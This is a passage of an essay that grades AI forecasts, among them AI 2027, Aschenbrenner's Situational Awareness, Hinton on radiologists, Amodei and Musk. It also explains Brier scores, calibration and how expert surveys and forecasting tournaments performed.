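| Mechanism | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall (2022) | False as worded; disputed on a narrower reading | Public record; the related claims did worst in davegoldblatt's dataset |
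| Mechanism | Marcus | Reliable AI needs hybrid systems | Disputed | No agreed grade |
| Mechanism | Zitron | Hallucinations will cap performance at the level of 2024 | False | Luu |
| Possibility | Zitron | There will never be progress towards AGI | Unresolved | Luu declined to grade it |

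## Recent enthusiasts: AI 2027, Situational Awareness and forecasts of replaced workers

Among recent enthusiasts' work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to Brooks's dated forecasts. It is a story about the near future, with numbers, that describes month by month how a leading American AI company, the fictional OpenBrain, hands over its programming and then its research to AI during 2027. AI systems in the story then build better AI systems until they far surpass people. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024.

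The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. People often quote the scenario as a prediction that it will arrive in 2027, which is more certain than the team was. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that he expected reality to be slower about four times in five. A scorer can already check the scenario's numbers for 2025 and much of 2026, but its predictions for 2027 are still open.

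### The grading of February 2026

The AI Futures Project graded its own 2025 forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It converted each numerical forecast into a pace, where 100% means reality was on schedule and 50% means it moved half as fast as the scenario. The headline figure was 65%, and different ways of combining the categories gave 58% to 66%.

Averaging the fifteen individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so they raise the average. The team thought computing power was a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than direct measures of ability, and preferred to weight each category equally. That choice is defensible, and it's reassuring that a team grading itself used the least flattering figures as its headline.

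| Measure | What the team predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Length of coding tasks that AI can do | A rising curve, which the team drew wrongly | 66% of the pace of the published curve |
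| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, though probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Already noticeable in early 2025, then growing | The late-2025 level was about what the team had assumed for early 2025 |

The best model gained 2.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the team had expected 13. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses group forecasts of 2025 progress, which were also too high on this test.

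The figure for coding tasks depends on which forecast one grades. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes with a given success rate. The team's published graph of expected time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a central path from the forecasting model behind it. The 66% is the right figure for judging what the team told the public, because readers saw that graph, while the 104% is better evidence about whether the team's method works.

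### Why research speed-up lagged most

The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and this was the measure that did worst. The team calls the speedup from AI assistance "uplift", so an uplift of 2 means working twice as fast. In July 2025, three months after AI 2027 came out, METR released a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project said the team had not known about this result and had set its uplift estimate for early 2025 too high. The team then lowered that starting point, and its new estimate for late 2025 came out close to the old one for early 2025.

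This produced a pace of only 17%. The blog Second Thoughts took that to mean uplift was 17% of what the team had predicted, and argued that uplift was the most important component of the forecast. Two team members objected in the comments but gave different explanations. Kokotajlo wrote that the slope of the line was similar to what they had expected, but the whole line was lower. Eli Lifland wrote that progress was 17% slower than predicted. That can't be right for the measure that lagged most, because it would mean a pace of 83%, among the better results. Kokotajlo's version fits the published explanation.

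If Kokotajlo is right, the error was mostly about the state of the world in April 2025. It still deserves a deduction, because someone who believed the original number would have thought that AI companies were much further along in automating themselves than they were.

Nobody has measured uplift well since then. METR (2026) ran a new experiment and found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but judged the results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Participants in a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Staff at Anthropic estimated an average uplift of four times in April 2026. These figures measure somewhat different things, but a forecaster could pick one to support almost any grade.

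### Later grades

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise came from changes to the measures they used. They dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which had done badly, and those about computing power in late 2025, which had mostly done well. They also split research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal models.

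Revenue was well ahead of the forecast by then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the story has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The team's biggest miss was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen showed no change, and the team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. That may be so, but the team was right to leave the miss on its record, because forecasters seldom question a measure that favours them.

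The events in the story are harder to grade than the numbers. The team thought its section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was a miss, since China doesn't appear to have merged its AI projects into one national effort. OpenBrain was also supposed to be secure against major criminal hackers by now, but the team judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was.

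FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists closer matches. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and the company keeps a later model internal in January 2027. In April 2026, nine months before that date, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws. Anthropic said these abilities had emerged from general improvements, and gave access to only about 40 organisations.

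FutureSearch's other matches are looser. In the story, officials push out individual "AI safety sympathizers" at a company that works closely with the government. In reality, the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge blocked the move. Both are conflicts over safety and loyalty, but a strict scorer wouldn't count the first as a prediction of the second. FutureSearch also isn't a neutral judge, because it helped make the original timeline forecast. It was the most cautious participant, and it moved its own median for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

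In November the research speed-up, the worst measure in February, apparently moved ahead of the scenario. A METR team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%.

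The evidence for the estimate is weak. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If 1.4 is right and AI's share is still 80%, AI is multiplying the pace by only about 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. The verdict "ahead of schedule" is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

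During 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding slipped to late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and by August 2026 it was November 2027. Revising a date in both directions as evidence arrives is a better sign than pushing it back a year every year, as Kurzweil has done with his date for life expectancy.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

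In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Alexander wrote in 2025 that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander co-wrote the sequel, AI 2027, so he had a reason to praise the essay, but others were impressed too, and OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after it appeared.

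Kokotajlo's 2021 essay anticipated training runs costing $100 million, American restrictions on exports of AI chips, and models that work through a problem in steps before answering. It was weaker on politics, where he expected AI propaganda to become a powerful force. He has since acknowledged that propaganda hasn't been as effective as he feared. Some critics thought this admission was about AI 2027, and he corrected them.

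Kokotajlo's good record from 2021 is evidence of his judgement, but weaker evidence for the later parts of AI 2027. His 2021 essay mostly extended existing trends, while those later parts describe AI doing research by itself, which nobody had seen. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 felt more speculative to him for this reason.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued from steady trends in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the software uses it. He expected each to grow roughly threefold a year, so that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

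A scorecard posted two years later, in June 2026, graded eight of his predictions. Its author stated beforehand what evidence would change each grade and disclosed that Claude had helped with the research and drafting.

| Prediction | Kind | Grade in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | Timeline | On track |
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | Mechanism, with a rate | On track |
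| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | Timeline | On track, ahead of his projections |
| Open-source models fade, and secret methods give the US a lasting lead | Timeline | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Timeline | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Timeline | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Timeline | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive military advantage in the 2030s | Timeline | Too early |

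Two earlier evaluations reached similar results. In June 2025 Nathan Delisle checked the trends in effective compute and found them roughly supported, although individual models fell above or below the trend line by up to a factor of about three. In March 2026 Jamie Harris evaluated the whole essay and found AI revenue well behind its sketch of about $100 billion, at $60 billion on the most generous count. Harris also thought that progress hadn't felt like the shocking leap Aschenbrenner described. The agreement counts for less because the June scorecard took its evidence on compute from Delisle and some of its evidence on revenue from Harris.

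Revenue has since grown quickly. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year by July 2026. But Aschenbrenner forecast that a single large company would reach that figure by about the middle of 2026, and neither had, so his forecast was a little too early.

The "wrong" grade caused the most argument. The scorecard's author noted that the best open models were three to six months behind the leading private ones, at a fraction of the price. A commenter replied that the private models were clearly ahead and that investors were betting on that lead. Both can be right, because Aschenbrenner's sentence contains two claims. He was wrong that open models would fade. His claim that a private lead will give a country a lasting advantage is unsettled, but it is less plausible if a rival can download a similar model a few months later. In August, Lifland and colleagues put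 the best Chinese models about four months behind on one index of ability, and suspected that the true gap was wider.

The grade "on track" also needs care, because the scorecard's evidence on college graduates was a score of about 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks. A model can match professionals on separate, well-described tasks without being able to do their jobs, and Aschenbrenner's conclusion about AGI depends on models being able to do the jobs.

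### Hinton and the radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this forecast as "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it missed. That label combines separate claims about accuracy, timing and how many radiologists hospitals would need.

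Hinton was partly right about accuracy on images. In January 2020, within the five years he had forecast, a Google team reported in *Nature* that its system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women later found that radiologists working with AI detected 29% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, while doing 44% less reading. Reading any scan that comes in is harder for AI. In a 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, experienced radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% a couple of months later, so the experienced radiologists' lead was shrinking fast.

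Hinton's claim came true on time if it covers only specific kinds of scan under test conditions. If it covers a radiologist's reading in general, it was false in 2021 and still false when the ten years ended this autumn. Most of the audience probably understood it in the general sense, since Hinton drew a conclusion about the whole profession.

He was wrong about the direction of demand for radiologists as well as the timing. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Reading images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, by one estimate, and doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper to read.

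Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Grades are based on what people wrote or said at the time, so his explanation can't change the grade. His advice also mattered more than his forecast, because radiologists take years to train. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals in 2026 would have been missing the radiologists who started training in 2016.

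### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, but most listeners probably took it to be the software industry's. On that reading, the 90% forecast had plainly failed by September 2025.

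Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) takes the more charitable reading of Amodei's forecast, that it was about Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the forecast, several articles reported that the company had reached 90%, but Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, judged that it hadn't. The clearest figure came in June 2026, when Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, reported that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's production code. Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, put it at more than 80% of the new code merged into the company's codebase. If Anthropic had passed 90%, it would probably have said so. So even on this reading, Amodei's forecast was still unfulfilled fifteen months after he made it, and his twelve-month forecast had failed too.

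How AI's share of code is measured matters as much as which company is measured. Merged production code leaves out throwaway scripts, which AI may write more often. The share is also a poor guide to how many programmers a company needs. If programmers write as many lines as before and AI adds nine times as many, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any human work.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, worded a similar forecast in a way that is easier to check. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding-agent projects, not counting autocomplete. A Meta employee could check this by counting how much of that code AI wrote.

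In May 2025, Amodei made a much larger claim about workers, telling the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The first year has passed, and Todd found no large effects on employment by October 2026. But the forecast runs until 2030, and because Amodei said only that this could happen, he would not be strictly wrong even if it hadn't happened by then.

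### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". The end of 2026 is less than four weeks away. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician could prove, but it can't yet do everything better than every person. This forecast will very probably fail too, and it would be a worse miss than the first because he said "for sure".

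Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars have been no more accurate. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's robotaxis did not begin carrying paying passengers until June 2025, in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the car.

Musk also made a claim about mechanism in 2019, when he said that any company relying on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, was "doomed". Waymo's cars use lidar, and they were carrying passengers without a driver years before Tesla's. Cameras alone may still be enough, but he was wrong that lidar was a dead end.

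### Dates, mechanisms and social effects

Claims about social effects usually include a date, which makes them timeline claims. The table lists them separately to show whether recent enthusiasts only predicted these effects too early or also misjudged how people would respond.

| Kind | Who | Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Whose grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | AI 2027 team | Numbers for 2025 and 2026 | Late overall, at 65% and then 70–90% of the pace; revenue ahead | AI Futures Project |
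| Timeline | Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 | Open | June 2026 scorecard |
| Timeline | Hinton | Deep learning beats radiologists by 2021 | True for some kinds of scan, false in general | Public record; AI Forecast Ledger says missed |
| Timeline | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | False | Redwood Research, AI Forecast Ledger |
| Timeline | Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | False | AI Forecast Ledger |
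| Timeline | Musk | A million robotaxis in 2020 | False | Public record |
| Mechanism | Aschenbrenner | More computing power and better algorithms keep raising ability | True so far | Delisle, June 2026 scorecard |
| Mechanism | AI 2027 team | AI that writes code will speed up AI research | Supported at Anthropic; size uncertain | METR |
| Mechanism | Musk | Companies that rely on lidar will fail | False so far | Public record |
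| Social effect | Hinton | Hospitals won't need new radiologists | False | Public record |
| Social effect | Aschenbrenner | Open models will fade | False | June 2026 scorecard |
| Social effect | AI 2027 team | China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | False so far | AI Futures Project |
| Social effect | Kokotajlo (2021) | AI propaganda becomes a powerful force | Weaker than he feared | Kokotajlo |
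| Social effect | AI 2027 team | Companies hold back their best hacking models | True, nine months early | FutureSearch |
| Social effect | Amodei | Half of entry-level office jobs could go within five years | Open | No grade yet |

The date errors are mostly modest. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the AI 2027 scenario takes about a year and a half. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months, or up to three times as long as they forecast. The chess milestone that Simon and Newell forecast took four times as long. Musk's errors on self-driving cars are larger.

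AI Forecast Ledger gives a much harsher impression, with one hit in five settled forecasts. The two results are compatible because Todd asks how late events were, while the ledger marks the "loudest" predictions as hit or missed, so an event that arrives a year late counts the same as one that never comes. Todd's answer is the one needed for deciding whether to prepare for a technology, and the ledger's is needed when planning for a particular year.

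The enthusiasts did best on mechanism. Aschenbrenner's trends have held, and the feedback loop in AI 2027 appears to have started, if METR's estimate is roughly right. Musk's attack on lidar is the exception. Recent enthusiasts have an advantage here over Simon and Newell, who relied on a method that hardly anyone had tried, whereas by 2024 Aschenbrenner could extend trends that had already run for years.

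The enthusiasts did worst on social effects, and more time doesn't correct most of those errors. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is further from coming true than when he made it. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade, but they have stayed close behind the leaders. Both forecasters inferred what people would do from what the technology could do, and overlooked people who had reasons to act differently, such as doctors who order more scans and Chinese companies that give their models away.

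Some of the enthusiasts' forecasts were too cautious about speed. The AI 2027 team underestimated revenue, and their August model gave very low odds to the acceleration that METR reported in November. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics in 2026. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

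## Measuring calibration when predictions carry probabilities

Scott Alexander gave a four-in-five chance that reality would move more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario. A scorer can't mark that forecast right or wrong by itself, because either outcome is consistent with it. Scorers can check calibration only across many claims that carry probabilities.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual measure in 1950, for judging weather forecasts. For each claim, the scorer takes the stated probability, subtracts the outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it didn't) and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all N claims:

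Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means being certain and wrong every time. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Forecasters who think a claim has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims at 90% and six come true. Each true claim adds 0.01 to the total and each false one adds 0.81, so the total is 3.30 and the average score is 0.33. Saying 60% each time would have scored 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster did worse than someone who said 50% each time, who would have scored 0.25, even though most of the claims came true.

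Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To measure calibration, the scorer groups the claims by stated probability. Each group has n claims at probability p, of which a share s came true. S is the share of all N claims that came true.

- Reliability = (1/N) × Σ n(p − s)². This is the penalty for poor calibration, so despite its name, a low figure is good.
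- Resolution = (1/N) × Σ n(s − S)². This is the credit for separating likely claims from unlikely ones.
- Uncertainty = S × (1 − S). This depends only on the outcomes, and is largest when half the claims come true.

In the example, reliability is (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09. Resolution is zero, because the forecaster gave every claim the same probability, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The total is 0.33. Someone who said 60% each time would have been perfectly calibrated but would still have had no resolution, because the forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone guess which six claims would come true.

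A forecaster who gets six of ten 90% claims right could just be unlucky. If the claims are independent, a forecaster whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time will get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time. But claims about AI are seldom independent. If all ten depended on whether one company released one model, a calibrated forecaster would miss all ten one time in ten.

### Padding a record

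Suppose the same forecaster adds ninety claims that hardly anyone doubts, such as "Google will still have a website in December", and gives each of them 99%. All ninety come true, so each adds only 0.0001 to the total, but the scorer now divides the total by 100 instead of 10.

To see whether the forecaster has improved, the scorer can compute skill, which compares the forecaster's score with that of a simple baseline:

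Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Positive skill means that the forecaster beat the baseline, and negative skill means that the baseline did better.

| Measure | Ten claims | With ninety near-certain claims added |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 96% |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| Skill against a baseline that says 60% on the first ten and 99% on the rest | −0.375 | −0.374 |
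| Skill against a baseline that gives every claim the overall hit rate | −0.375 | +0.14 |

The padded score looks ten times better, but the forecaster knows nothing more about the ten claims that were in doubt. Against a baseline that treats easy and hard claims alike, the forecaster even looks skilful. Uncertainty has fallen from 0.24 to 0.04, and the forecaster gains a little resolution by giving the trivial claims a higher probability than the others. Against a baseline that also assigns 99% to the easy claims, skill stays near −0.37, because that baseline gains as much from them as the forecaster does.

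While reviewing Zitron's record, Luu imagined a writer who makes an unlimited number of near-tautological predictions at 99.99%, all of them correct. The writer's Brier score would look excellent, but readers would still have no reason to trust the predictions that people argue about.

The table's 60% baseline is calculated from the results, so it is stricter than any forecast available beforehand. Scorers usually choose a baseline they can fix in advance, such as "nothing will change", "the current trend will continue", a market price or the median forecast of a group.

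### Words in place of numbers

Simon, Minsky, Dreyfus and Lighthill stated no probabilities for their famous claims, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. The 70% in Turing's forecast was the interrogator's chance of guessing right, not Turing's confidence in the forecast. I. J. Good thought a useful artificial brain was more likely than not within a century, so a scorer knows only that his probability was above 50%.

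Forecasters had little reason to give probabilities, since few readers expected them and nobody was going to score the predictions. Writers who want a large audience still have a reason to avoid them. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks people win a following by taking positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt".

A scorer can translate the words into numbers, but people mean very different things by the same words. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, and his colleagues wrote that there was a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

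When a forecaster uses words instead of numbers, the calibration result can depend heavily on the probability the scorer assigns to those words. Suppose a forecaster says "certainly" about ten claims and eight come true. If the scorer reads "certainly" as 80%, the Brier score is 0.16 and the calibration is perfect. If the scorer reads it as 99%, the Brier score rises slightly to 0.196, but a calibrated forecaster would get two or more of the ten claims wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

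Luu judged from the wording that some of Zitron's claims expressed at least 99.9999% confidence. The Brier penalty for a wrong claim is nearly the same at 99% (0.98) as at 99.9999% (1.00). On the logarithmic score, another common measure, the penalty rises from 4.6 to 13.8, so the scorer's guess about a few decimal places would dominate the result. Luu's main point doesn't depend on the exact probability. People should almost never be wrong about things they call absurd, so someone who often is must be overconfident.

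Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence but gave no percentages. A scorer can check whether the ones he was surest of came true more often than the others, which tests something like resolution. Without percentages, though, a scorer can't tell whether he was too sure of them.

### Expert surveys

Many AI researchers have given probabilities in surveys. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine learning researchers about 32 specific tasks, such as transcribing speech or winning at a particular video game. For each, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey, noted that experts expected many of these milestones within a decade, so comparing their predictions with what happened would later show how reliable they were.

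Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the milestones in February 2023. By his count, AI had reached ten of the 32, and the experts' median answers implied about nine. He first calculated a Brier score of 0.19, but readers disputed some of his verdicts in the comments. One pointed out that DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions. Levermore changed that milestone to false and another, explaining the moves in a computer game, to true. His corrected score for the experts is 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner.

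Their dates were therefore not badly biased in either direction, but a score of 0.21 is weak evidence of skill. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would come true, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore's method counts against the experts because he rounded their forecasts down. If they gave a task 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he scored them as saying 10%. When he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the experts had some idea which tasks would come first.

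A single verdict can noticeably change the score. Levermore had marked "write a high school history essay that gets high marks" as false because the ChatGPT essays he could find had received poor grades. After Microsoft released a stronger chatbot for its Bing search engine, he calculated that marking the claim true would raise the experts' score to 0.24. His rounded forecast for it was 10%, so the change would increase its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81.

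AI moved faster than the experts expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The experts had given a 90% chance that a machine could beat people at Angry Birds by then. Nobody had done it, probably because no leading company had tried. The survey question was about what a company *could* do within a year, but a scorer can only see what companies did, so this part of the shortfall in games is weak evidence about AI's abilities.

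The forecasts in the next survey, in mid-2022, were worse. One commenter found in its data that experts placed several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached a few months later and at least one that AI had already reached. The commenter suspected that the 2016 experts had been lucky. Levermore agreed that many of the new forecasts looked bad, but thought others had moved sensibly, such as the median for answering open-ended questions, which had dropped from ten years to about three.

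Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2016, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median of ten years. Those asked instead for the chance of this within ten years gave a median of 27.5%, when consistency would require 50%. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected an even chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047, but of AI being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. A scorer could therefore call the same experts too optimistic or too cautious, depending on which answer the scorer used.

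### Test scores and the Olympiad

Surveys that ask people to predict test scores are easier to judge, because the actual scores are published. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting AI's scores on four tests. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but it scored 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and overestimated progress on recognizing images deliberately altered to mislead the system.

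Steinhardt, who admits that he had also underestimated progress, registered his own forecasts for the following year and checked them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated the actual scores the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

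A larger experiment supports the review. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, or superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

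The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters much more so, and overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, far below the 0.32 million the superforecasters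 predicted and the 0.60 million the experts predicted. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly, so "no change" was usually close to right. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still not clearly better than extending the trend.

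In November 2021, two well-known writers on AI risk had already disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, put an 8% chance on this happening in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said at least 16%, though he had spent less time on his estimate. Christiano recorded both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* before the first of these contests.

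AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which Christiano had given 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano accepted the result. Both men had poor Brier scores on this question, 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, where 0 is perfect. Christiano had proposed a different measure, which compares the probabilities the two men gave to what happened. Yudkowsky's was twice as high, which earns him one bit of credit, about as much as calling a single coin toss correctly. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Reporting only that Yudkowsky won could hide how little one question can show, and that he too thought gold unlikely.

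People following the exchange gave higher odds. One commenter said 30%. On Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions, the market's probability was 58% until a trader bet it down to 40%, calling this "a steal on the merits".

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests. He fixed a rule for choosing that problem: number 6, unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In 2024 Google DeepMind's system solved number 6, an algebra problem that only five contestants solved, but it failed number 3, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under his rule. In 2025 the systems that won gold all failed number 6. Christiano was therefore right about the hardest problem, although someone who chose it based on the contestants' marks in 2024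 might have ruled against him.

A commenter who had served on the jury of another hard competition had warned that the two forecasts were too close together. He argued that a machine could win gold on the more mechanical problems without coming near to solving the hardest one. That is close to what happened in 2025. Several AI systems then got perfect scores at the 2026 contest, one year too late for the forecast.

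### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people in December 2024 and January 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior. About three quarters had worked or studied in AI, most of those for five years or less. As a group they were enthusiasts about the speed of progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters also saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

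With each forecast, participants could give a range they expected to contain the result 80% of the time. Between 111 and 149 participants gave a valid range, depending on the question.

| Question | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
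| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
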